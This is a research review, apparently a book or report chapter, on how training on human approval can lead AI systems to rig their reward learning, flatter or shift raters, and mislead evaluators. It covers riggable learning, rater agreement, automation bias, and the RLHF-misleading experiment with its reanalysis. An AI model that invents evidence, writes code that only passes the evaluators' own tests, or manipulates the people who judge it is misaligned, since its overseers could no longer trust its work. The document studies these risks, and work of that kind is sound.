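Suppose the assistant's careful replies to insomnia patients usually mention a particular brand of herbal tea, while its careless ones don't. The physician prefers the careful replies for their care. But a reward model trained on her choices may also learn to reward mentions of the tea, and further training then makes the assistant mention it more often. The paper is about biases of this kind, such as brand promotion and political propaganda.

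The assistant has changed the reward model's version of the physician's standard of good advice, but not the standard itself. It did this through the replies it wrote, which were the only ones she could choose between. A single batch of ratings may be enough if the assistant already has the habit when it writes the replies. Freezing the reward model afterwards would then preserve the bias.

### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

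*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines when an agent can steer the process by which it learns what to pursue. The paper describes a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reward function, given the complete history of the agent's actions and observations. The agent tries to score well by the reward function it ends up with.

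A learning process is uninfluenceable if the history matters only as evidence. The environment determines the right reward function, or at least its probabilities, and the agent's observations help it work out which environment it is in. In symbols, with R for a reward function, h for the history and μ for a possible environment,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over all the environments. The agent's actions can reveal the answer but cannot change it.

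A learning process is unriggable if, at every point, the expected final reward function is the same whatever the agent does next. Otherwise, it is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with an envelope. An agent told to follow the reward function somebody put in the envelope an hour ago has an uninfluenceable learning process. If the agent must instead follow whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, the process is riggable, because the agent can write the contents itself.

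The main example is a child choosing between banking and medicine, who adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks. The banker reward function gives 10 for success as a banker, while the doctor reward function gives only 1 for success as a doctor. If the parents are certain to agree, the child learns a fact by asking, and the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent is independently equally likely to give either answer, the process is unriggable, because asking the mother gives the same odds as asking the father. It is still influenceable, because the child's choice of parent determines the answer whenever the parents disagree. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose its own reward function by choosing whom to ask.

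Riggability can lead to a strange result. Suppose that asking the mother costs one point under both reward functions.

| The child's choice | Value by the banker function | Value by the doctor function | Function the child adopts | Reward it receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father scores higher under both reward functions, but the child asks the mother because doing so makes the banker function the one that applies. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabeling of its reward functions would make the optimal agent do this. An optimal agent in an unriggable process therefore never does it. A particular riggable process might not produce the behaviour either unless its reward functions are relabeled.

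Something similar could happen to the insomnia patient. Suppose the assistant's opening questions determine whether a strict sleep specialist or a lenient general practitioner rates the transcript. The assistant might ask a dozen useless questions that both raters dislike, because asking them sends the transcript to the general practitioner.

An agent can also gain by not asking. In one of the paper's small simulations, the agent had learned that both parents would answer "doctor". But as long as it asked neither, its standard remained an even mixture of the two reward functions. It therefore went straight to the money, which was worth 4.9 by the mixed standard and −0.1 by the standard both parents would have given.

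Unriggable processes have problems too. Armstrong and colleagues imagine that a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and that the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it scores when the other side wins. The chance that its reward function favours white stays at one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent now only has to lose, which is much easier.

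According to Armstrong and colleagues, a process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for online reward modeling, because the physician's ability to correct the reward model after seeing what B did to her patients also lets the assistant influence it. The alternative is to settle the standard rigorously in advance, which seems very hard to do for medical advice.

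### When the rater's own standard changes

Armstrong and colleagues study which reward function an agent will learn. Carroll and colleagues instead study people whose reward functions change. In their model, a person has a cognitive state, θ, at each step, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates the AI's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change the state of the world, the person's cognitive state, or both.

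To say that an AI influenced someone, we need to know what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy as the baseline, under which the AI always does nothing, and call the way the person's reward function changes under it "natural evolution". A policy influences the reward if it changes the probabilities of the different ways the reward function could evolve, compared with inaction. An objective creates incentives for reward influence if every policy optimal for it influences the reward.

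The person in this definition need not be the user. If she is the physician, θ includes her beliefs about insomnia, her patience and her taste for reassurance. Inaction is harder to define in her case, because without transcripts she has nothing to rate. One reasonable baseline might be how her standards would have developed if she had rated replies from a fixed model.

The definition also treats teaching and manipulation alike. A transcript influences the physician whether it correctly persuades her that spending less time in bed helps or wrongly persuades her that naps do. Carroll and colleagues argue that when an AI changes a user, the formal model alone may not settle which of the user's successive standards should count. An objective standard makes this easier to settle for raters, because the change was an improvement if the physician's new verdicts match patients' recovery better than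 her old ones did. But the optimizer benefits from either kind of change only to the extent that her verdicts become more favorable.

Suppose one output lowers the physician's approval by 0.1 now, because she finds it a bit soft, but leads her to value reassurance. Her approval then rises by 0.05 in each of the next ten rounds. An agent that counts those rounds has a reason to shift her values, because its net gain is 10 × 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.4. An agent that counts only the present round has no such reason, because it loses 0.1.

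The first agent recovers its initial loss after two later rounds and gains from the third onward. If it discounts the future, giving each round a fixed fraction of the previous round's weight, the output brings a net gain only when that fraction is above about two thirds.

Repeated contact with the same rater matters just as much. If five physicians share the rating equally and only one of them reads this output, she will rate about two of the next ten rounds. The expected gain is then 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, which only offsets what the agent loses by teaching her. With more raters, trying to teach her would leave the agent worse off.

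Carroll and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which a recommender system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. The first exposure scores −100 by his original standard, but each later one scores +100 by his new standard, so influencing him is the best policy when the system plans at least three steps ahead. They also prove a general result for simple models in which the person has two possible reward functions, the AI's actions have predictable effects, and a switch from one reward function to the other cannot be undone. If the long-run average reward after the switch is higher than any policy could achieve without it, a system that plans far enough ahead always has an incentive to influence the person. Both results assume that the person's current standard determines the reward at each step, much as it would if the person gave new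 ratings each time.

### Horizon, capability and a stable rater

Carroll and colleagues list standard RLHF for language models among the set-ups that resemble a myopic objective, which ignores future rewards. A policy trained this way would not learn to give the physician the lesson, but only because the lesson lowers her immediate approval. If the same output had immediately raised her approval by 0.1, the myopic policy would have chosen it and influenced her as a side effect.

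A long horizon can even be safer. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, clickbait attracts users today but makes them trust the recommendations less tomorrow, so it is optimal only for a system that doesn't look ahead. A reply that flattered the physician today but made her suspicious for the next ten rounds would be similar. Short-horizon training therefore removes some incentives to influence raters but leaves others.

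A model can also influence the physician within a single round, since she reads the reply before she judges it. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare RLHF to an additional objective, which judges everything by the person's final cognitive state. They suggest that RLHF may lead a model to win annotators over with flattery or an authoritative tone, or by hiding information. A policy that does this exploits the physician, and if the effect lasts until she reads the next transcript, the policy has also shifted how she judges.

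Developers might lengthen the horizon without intending to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses recommender systems that developers repeatedly retrain and adjust. Each training run may optimize only short-term measures, but the whole sequence could still favour long-term manipulation if that increases profits. The same could happen with the insomnia assistant. If a developer compared two versions after eleven rounds, the one that had led the physician to value reassurance would be 0.4 points ahead, and the developer might well keep it.

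An agent with an incentive doesn't necessarily act on it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that a system may have had too little data or training, may lack the capacity, or may have settled on another strategy that works fairly well. They also note that a system with little power to affect people probably has no incentive to try, because the effort wouldn't be worthwhile. Everitt and Hutter study incentives because incentives indicate how agents would behave as their capabilities increase. The second insomnia example requires much more capability than the first. The policy can exploit the physician just by finding a reply that she likes too much, but to shift her judgment it has to find one that she likes less today and that still affects her judgment ten rounds later.

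So far the physician has had a definite standard, whether fixed or changing. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, gives some reason to doubt that raters have one. In an experiment where people compared unfamiliar texts, they failed to notice 91 percent of secret swaps of their stated preferences. Wu concludes that the way researchers elicit preferences shapes the preferences they get. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries to use this effect, with interfaces designed to change the preferences people express without changing their underlying reward function. There the researchers control the interface, but an assistant writes most of what its rater reads, so it might be able to change her verdicts round after round without teaching her anything that lasts.

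## Studies of expert raters: how far they agree and how easily they are swayed

Whether an assistant could influence the insomnia physician in these ways depends on how far expert raters agree and how easily they are swayed. Some researchers have compared the scores that several experts gave to the same AI responses. Others have given doctors or annotators wrong advice and measured how often they followed it.

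Agreement among expert raters is easier to measure than how easily they are swayed. If one physician gives a reply three out of ten and another gives it eight, they can't both be right about how much it would help the patient. The policy will learn from whichever score reaches the training data, or from their average.

### Three psychiatrists with different priorities

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses to messages about mental health. The researchers wrote the messages themselves, which covered problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions, eating disorders and ADHD, and gave 90 of them to each of four language models. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales together and practising on examples. Each then worked alone, without knowing which model had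 written a response, and scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and the severity of potential harm. This produced 1,080 sets of eight scores.

Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Scores in such a study vary partly because the responses differ and partly because the raters do. One rater may be stricter than another, or may see a problem that the other misses. The ICC is the share of the total variance that comes from the responses:

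ICC = variance between responses / (variance between responses + variance from raters and other error).

An ICC of 1 would mean that the psychiatrists always gave the same response the same score, while an ICC of 0 would mean that differences between the responses explained none of the variation in the scores. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 indicates poor agreement.

The psychiatrists' ICC ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly a response acknowledges an AI's limits) to 0.295 for active listening. Across all the factors together it was 0.27, so about 73 percent of the variance came from the raters and measurement error.

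The ICC can be low even when raters disagree only slightly, if the responses are so similar in quality that they account for little of the variance in scores. The psychiatrists' scores differed by about half a point on average, which is modest on a five-point scale but could easily determine which of two candidate replies a reward model learns to score higher.

Raters disagreed somewhat more where mistakes would be most dangerous. The average deviation was 0.60 points for responses that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for responses about ADHD. According to the abstract, suicide and self-harm was the most divisive category, but the detailed results show slightly more disagreement over responses that might reinforce hallucinations.

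After the rating was finished, Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist for about an hour. Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and gave the highest scores overall. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make them close the chat. Expert C emphasized the user's culture and circumstances, and was the strictest rater.

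These priorities explain the boundary scores well. Expert C gave a high mark only if a response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few responses did, so Expert C scored 332 of the 360 as 2. Expert A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 responses that Expert A scored 4 for boundaries, Expert C scored 163 as 2.

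Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement was principled, and that averaging the scores creates a standard that none of the three psychiatrists holds. The evidence is strong for boundaries but weaker for the other factors, because the interviews came afterwards and involved only three people. Each psychiatrist also rated each response only once, so we can't rule out that some of the variance is ordinary inconsistency in each psychiatrist's own scoring.

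If the three psychiatrists' scores for boundaries were averaged for training, comparisons between responses would mostly reflect the other two raters, because Expert C gave nearly every response the same score. But if a policy learned to add a one-sentence reminder that raised Expert C's score from 2 to 5, the average would rise by a full point. The policy would get that point for every user, even if the reminder helped only some of them.

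The psychiatrists' disagreement is compatible with an objective standard of benefit that they could only guess at from the text. They complained that they couldn't see who had written a message or what happened to that person later. Expert B's worry about cold replies is partly a prediction about what users will do, which someone could test by following up with them. Jafari and colleagues suggest that in such domains people construct the ground truth rather than discover it, but that is hard to infer from the ratings alone.

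### Studies in which experts agreed

Raters agreed much better on a more structured task. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested VERA-MH, an automated safety evaluation that currently covers suicide risk. They simulated 90 conversations in which one language model played a user and another was the chatbot. Six licensed clinicians rated the conversations, and three of them independently judged each one.

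The clinicians judged five aspects of each conversation, such as whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk and whether it guided the user to human care. They filled in a form with 30 specific items, and the most serious problem they identified determined whether the chatbot's behaviour was rated as best practice, suboptimal or potentially very harmful. They could also mark an aspect as not relevant.

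Bentley and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance and negative for agreement worse than chance. Their clinicians reached 0.77. Jafari and colleagues also calculated alpha for their psychiatrists and got 0.15 overall and −0.20 for boundaries, so different statistics alone don't explain the contrast between the studies.

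There are several possible explanations. Raters probably agree more easily on whether a chatbot gave a specific crisis resource than on how empathetic it was. The simulated users also ranged from people at no risk to people in immediate danger, which may have made the differences between conversations clearer. The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH. They received training beforehand and feedback after every 30 conversations, and Jafari and colleagues warn that prolonged calibration can lead raters to conform to a group instead of judging independently. Neither study separated these explanations.

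Even in this study, the three clinicians disagreed on about a quarter of the 450 verdicts. When two of them disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". This may be partly because a single item could move a verdict from one end of the scale to the other.

*PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) shows that raters' agreement can vary widely between questions about the same text. The paper presents a way for language models to refuse dangerous requests while supporting the person who made them. Two people rated 50 of the resulting answers on four criteria. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was high for two criteria and low for the other two.

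| Criterion | Scale | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer refuse the request? | Yes or no | 0.85 |
| Does it point to outside help? | Yes or no | 0.89 |
| How well does it use a psychological strategy? | 1 to 5 | 0.20 |
| How well does it fit the person's situation? | 1 to 5 | 0.29 |

The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because this version of kappa counts a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement. Only one of the raters had training in psychology, so the low figures do not purely reflect disagreement between experts. Still, raters probably do find it easier to spot a helpline number than to judge whether advice suits someone.

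A developer who wants consistent labels therefore has a reason to prefer the yes-or-no criteria, but a response can meet these without helping much. Barmina and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on thousands of examples built from 14 handwritten responses. According to their model judge, the share of answers pointing to outside help rose from 65 percent to almost 100 percent, while the average score for fitting the person's situation fell from 3.9 to 3.4. Some answers treated harmless questions as crises or suggested the wrong kind of service. This shows that a criterion raters agree on can improve while one they find harder to judge gets worse. The model was not exploiting an evaluator, however, because it learned by imitation and received no reward from the judge.

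### Why agreement is not accuracy

If ten physicians had learned the same mistaken rule about naps, they would agree about replies that mention naps and would all be wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) makes this point about testing AI systems on simulated users. If the simulated users behave unlike real ones, raters can agree perfectly about how well a system served them and still learn little about how it performs with real people.

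The earlier formula for a verdict, V = B + E, can be extended to a panel of raters. Split the error into a part S that all the raters share and a part I that differs from one rater to the next. Rater i's verdict is then

Vᵢ = B + S + Iᵢ.

If the individual errors are independent, averaging n raters reduces only those errors:

error variance of the mean = variance of S + (variance of I) / n.

Suppose B, S and I are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. The table shows the error variance for panels of different sizes, and the benefit the patient can expect if the developer generates a thousand replies and keeps the one with the highest average verdict.

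| Raters | Error variance of the mean | Expected benefit of the chosen reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 2.3 |

Ten raters are clearly better than one, but adding ninety more helps very little. An evaluator who made no errors would pick a reply worth 3.2, while a panel of this kind, of any size, can't get much above 2.3.

An optimizer can exploit the errors that raters share. If some physicians overrate replies that cite guidelines and others underrate them, their errors roughly cancel out in the average, and a policy gains little from adding citations. But if they all overrate confident replies, the policy gains from sounding confident, however large the panel is. A policy can exploit individual raters' errors mainly when it can affect who does the rating, as the assistant did when its opening questions sent the transcript to a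 lenient general practitioner.

Agreement statistics can't distinguish shared error from benefit, because both make all the raters score one reply above another. With the variances above, the ICC for single raters is 2/3, although benefit accounts for only 1/3 of the variance in a verdict. If the variance of the shared error rises from 1 to 3, the raters agree more but become less accurate, as the ICC rises to 4/5 and benefit's share falls to 1/5.

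The same reasoning applies to the three psychiatrists. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, a panel of nine psychiatrists like them would have an overall reliability above 0.75, which is conventionally considered excellent. Reaching that level for boundaries would take 32 psychiatrists. Another panel of the same size from the same population would then produce much the same averages, so the labels would be stable, but we still would not know whether patients do better after reading high-scoring responses.

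Model judges are a more extreme example. When Bentley and colleagues ran GPT-4o five times on the same conversations, its verdicts agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.98 and with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81. Running the same judge repeatedly therefore removes few of its errors, because it makes nearly the same ones each time. The four model judges in the study missed 15 to 23 percent of the cases that the clinicians' consensus rated as potentially very harmful.

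The clinicians' consensus is also only a substitute for the outcome. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgment predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance. Clinicians could agree on how a chatbot should respond to someone at risk while sharing mistaken beliefs about who is at risk.

Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected statistic for agreement between raters. Caban chose the papers to illustrate particular kinds of problem, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

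### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right 82.3 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5 percent of the time when it was wrong. If they had ignored the suggestions, their accuracy should have been about the same in both cases.

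*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews this and other evidence on how AI affects doctors' diagnoses. In one trial, wrong advice from a language model misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI literacy. In an eye-tracking study, readers of scans became less accurate when the AI had missed a cancer. Sánchez classifies such findings as signals from single studies or limited designs, which don't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

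*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more accurate, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. Liu and colleagues also report that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when advice is harder to check. Explanations don't reliably help, and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation. This last finding is worrying for anyone who trains a policy on physicians' verdicts, because the policy writes the explanations as well as the advice.

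But doctors don't always do what a model tells them. In a randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on difficult diagnostic cases and physicians without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, so the physicians with access apparently didn't use a lot of its good advice.

Experts can also be right to defer to an AI system. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 100,000 participants, AI support raised the number of cancers detected from 5.0 to 6.4 per thousand women. How far experts follow a system seems to vary with the task, how the system presents its advice and how easily they can check that advice.

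In one study that Sánchez discusses, the rate at which colonoscopists found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after they began using AI routinely. The study compared periods before and after AI was introduced, so something else may have caused the decline. If AI caused the decline, the doctors were shifted evaluators in the sense used above, since they would later judge the same images differently. This could happen without any system gaining from it.

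It is unclear whether such figures overstate or understate the risk that a physician rating transcripts will be swayed. They may understate it because nobody had optimized the wrong advice to persuade the doctors who received it. A policy that tries many replies and keeps those that physicians accept might find much more convincing mistakes than a researcher would choose. But these doctors were making a diagnosis with an adviser's help, and a physician whose job is to grade the advice may read it more sceptically from the start, in which case the figures could overstate the risk.

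### Annotators who review a model's labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 2025) studied a task closer to grading. They hired 410 non-expert crowdworkers to label excerpts from recorded community discussions. In the main experiment, the workers read 200 excerpts about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York and chose from 20 labels, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

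Some of the workers labeled the excerpts unaided. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text attributed to AI, or as highlights already on the screen. These workers could still choose different labels.

Without suggestions, the majority chose 40 percent of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, this rose to between 81 and 87 percent, depending on the format. The share that all five workers chose rose from 8 percent to as much as 38 percent. With suggestions, the workers felt more confident in their answers but were no faster.

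Schroeder and colleagues then used both sets of human labels as the answer key for testing GPT-4. They scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds more of the right labels and lower when it adds wrong ones. GPT-4's labels were the same in both tests, but they scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as text. When the researchers repeated this with Llama 3.1 and its suggestions, that model's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

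The suggestions would also have changed what a health department learned from the discussions. In the unaided labels, only four excerpts mentioned basing a vaccination decision on data, the fewest for any personal motive. In the labels from workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions, 19 did.

A suggestion that every rater sees can turn individual error into shared error. Suppose that, in the panel formula, it moves half of the individual variance into the shared part, so that the shared variance rises from 1 to 1.5 and the individual variance falls from 1 to 0.5. A single rater's error variance stays at 2, but the error variance for the average of ten raters rises from 1.1 to 1.55. The ICC also rises, from 0.67 to 0.83, so a developer who looked only at agreement would think the labels had improved.

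GPT-4's influence may have improved the workers' labels. The task was subjective, the unaided workers agreed only moderately, and GPT-4 may sometimes have noticed things that they missed. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to verify which labels are more correct. But even good labels are a poor test of GPT-4 if GPT-4 influenced them, because the test can't detect the mistakes that the workers copied.

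The same could happen if a developer showed the insomnia physicians a model judge's score before they gave their own, whether to save time or to help them notice errors. Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would be less influenced than crowdworkers, but the radiologists' results suggest that expertise alone would not prevent the problem. GPT-4's suggestions were also just its best attempt at the task, and nobody had trained it to produce labels that people would accept.

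### People who learn whether an assistant is right

A rater might become harder to influence after seeing an assistant make mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 hard two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability. People in a preliminary study got only 47 percent of them right.

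The participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth conversation showed how much this record affected how willing people were to believe the model.

Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation adjusted their trust. After four conversations, the assistant persuaded them 67 percent of the time if it had been consistently right and 21 percent if it had been consistently wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 percent for the reliable assistant and 48 percent for the unreliable one. Jones and colleagues found no real difference between these two figures, so these participants had not learned whether to trust the assistant.

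A physician who rates transcripts on the day of the chat is usually like the participants without feedback, because she doesn't learn which patients recovered. Experience may therefore make her more consistent without making her much better at recognizing advice that only sounds good.

Feedback also has a weakness, because a good record can lead people to trust an assistant's later false answers. In the first experiment, which gave undergraduates feedback, an assistant that had been right four times moved their confidence towards its fifth answer by an estimated 45 points. The estimate was 46 points when the fifth answer was false. Only 24 participants saw a false answer after four correct ones, so this second estimate is rough, but there is no sign that they noticed the change.

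An expert's knowledge might protect her from being misled on questions where these participants knew little. Across the experiments, the assistants argued more successfully for true answers than for false ones only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. This suggests that a sleep specialist would be harder to mislead about a treatment she prescribes every week than about a rare drug interaction.

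Of the persuasive strategies Jones and colleagues analysed, flattery was most strongly associated with success. They didn't assign strategies at random, so flattery may not have caused the success. Still, the result fits Carroll and colleagues' suggestion that RLHF may lead models to flatter annotators.

The participants could also reply to the assistant, which a physician reading a finished transcript can't do. Conversations were considerably more persuasive than short messages that only stated an answer, so the physician may be less easily swayed than the participants were. But a transcript also contains the assistant's arguments, and none of the four experiments tested how much a written argument alone would have swayed the participants.

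## Experiments that train language models on human approval

The radiologists and crowdworkers saw suggestions that nobody had optimized to win their approval. To measure the effect of such optimization, researchers need a task with known right answers, versions of a model from before and after the training, and people to judge the outputs of both.

### Two tasks with known answers

Wen and colleagues ran such an experiment on two tasks. In the reading task, the model answered questions from the QuALITY dataset about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. In the programming task, it had to write programs to solve difficult coding problems from the APPS dataset.

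They started with models of about seven billion parameters, which they had first trained to imitate good answers. They then applied reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model imitated people who had judged answers and arguments of this kind without a time limit.
- Also for reading, a general reward model had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the outputs of two models and pick the better one.
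- For programming, the reward was whether the program passed the two easiest tests, the stand-in for hurried evaluators described earlier.

New evaluators then judged the outputs. On the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to read the passage and the model's argument and decide which answer was right. On the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training. Wen and colleagues had hired more people but dropped those who did very badly in a practice round. Some of those dropped had blindly agreed with the model, so the remaining evaluators were probably harder to fool than the original group.

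Each task used 250 questions. Correctness barely changed with training, but approval rose in all three set-ups. The last column of the table gives the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as right. The researchers calculated it on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
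|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than right. The error rate rose for 71 percent of the evaluators in that set-up and for nine of the ten programmers, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. The evaluators used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become lazier.

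The two tasks have different standards of correctness. The answer key for QuALITY came from people without a time limit, so the reading experiment compares hurried people's verdicts with unhurried people's. That is reasonable for questions about a story, which careful readers can usually settle, but it would be less reasonable for insomnia. In APPS, correctness depended on tests rather than anyone's verdict on the finished program.

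### How the trained models won approval

Both the original reading model and the trained one made up evidence. The original model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and its arguments could switch from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model argued more consistently and invented better evidence. In one answer about open-access publishing, it gave false statistics, and the evaluator agreed with the answer because of them.

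The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed the tests evaluators wrote. One such program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8 percent of the full test set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators had to rely more on their own simple tests. The reward can't have favoured unreadable code directly, because test results don't depend on readability, so the loss of readability was presumably a side effect of something else in the training.

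Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, using the answer key for reading and the full set of tests for programming. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This is good evidence that the choice of reward mattered, and that reinforcement learning alone does not make wrong outputs so convincing. On the reading task, these models' explanations were often unconvincing, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure.

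An earlier method for catching misleading outputs by looking inside the model did little better than random guessing on the programs from this experiment, where nobody had planted flaws. It had detected deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly in another model's programs.

The trained models exploited their evaluators without shifting them. The people in the final study had given no feedback during training, so the models can't have learned their individual habits. The models had instead learned what appealed to a stand-in for other people, and much of it also worked on the people in the study. We would expect this from the argument about distant physicians, provided the experiment resembles ordinary training.

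### A reanalysis of the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll doubt the experiment's evidence. They had planned to build on the experiment, but when they reran the reading task, their trained models answered with the same letter about 98 percent of the time. They report two major problems in the original code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), a post in the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR.

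The first problem was that the code cut each story given to the policy to 482 tokens, about a tenth of its average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the questions, and it classified 86 to 88 percent as insufficient. The second problem was that the reward models never received the story during this training. They received only the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument. The policy could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward models, with no text to check it against, could reward little except a plausible argument.

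Even a careful reader of the original paper could hardly have noticed this. Its appendix doesn't list the story among the reward model's inputs, but it doesn't list it among the policy's inputs either, even though the policy received part of it.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, which required replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before it answered. They also told the reward model to distrust quotations that weren't in the story. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed at roughly 50 percent, the same as guessing between two answers. In the repaired one, training on an imperfect reward model raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward also rose.

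Chandna and colleagues also tested the new model and new instructions with the stories shortened again and hidden from the reward model. Accuracy remained close to guessing, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But the reward hacking disappeared even without the story. Elsewhere in the post, they say the two problems entirely explain the original reward hacking. This test doesn't support such a strong claim, because the newer model or the new instructions may have been enough to remove the reward hacking.

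They counted reward hacking only when the reward rose and accuracy fell. Under that definition, a policy that became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed at 50 percent wouldn't count, even though the original study found something close to this with human evaluators.

The reanalysis has other limits, some of which its authors attribute to a tight computing budget. They repaired only one of the three set-ups. They didn't retrain with the task-specific reward model, which had produced the rise from 41.0 to 65.1 percent, although the story was missing there too and they see no reason why it would be unaffected. They found that the programming set-up cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit might have encouraged dense code, which would explain why the programs became harder to read, but they didn't test this. They also ran no new study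 with human evaluators.

They consider it clear that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and add that this has already happened in production systems trained on user feedback. They question how strongly those incentives take effect when developers train in the normal way on the judgments of paid annotators.

### The original authors' reply

The original authors replied that they had intended the reward models to be flawed in order to study the effects of flawed supervision. They said they had never instructed a model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception. In their view, hiding the story from the reward model simulates people who have too little time to check a long text, and shortening inputs is common among developers who can't afford to train on long ones. They accept that the line between intended and unintended deception is debatable.

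The reply is more persuasive about the reward model than about the policy, because real evaluators often lack the information that would settle a question. The physician who rates a transcript on the day of the chat is in much the same position as a reward model that hasn't seen the story. The reading experiment may therefore be a better model of advice on well-being than of reading comprehension, where a developer could supply the text.

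However, giving the policy so little information is harder to defend. A capable medical assistant knows a lot about insomnia, and giving good advice is one way it can earn approval. The original reading policy mostly lacked that option, and the policy in the repaired experiment improved when it had it. The 24-point rise in the false positive rate is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of ordinary RLHF. It is still evidence that persuasive habits learned from an uninformed evaluator can work on better-informed ones, because the people in the study had access to the whole passage, though for only three minutes.

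The programming result has been challenged less so far, mostly because nobody has rerun the experiment. But it used only ten evaluators, and the training reward came from two automatic tests, so it shows what can happen when a model learns from a substitute for human checking and people then check its work in a similar way.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

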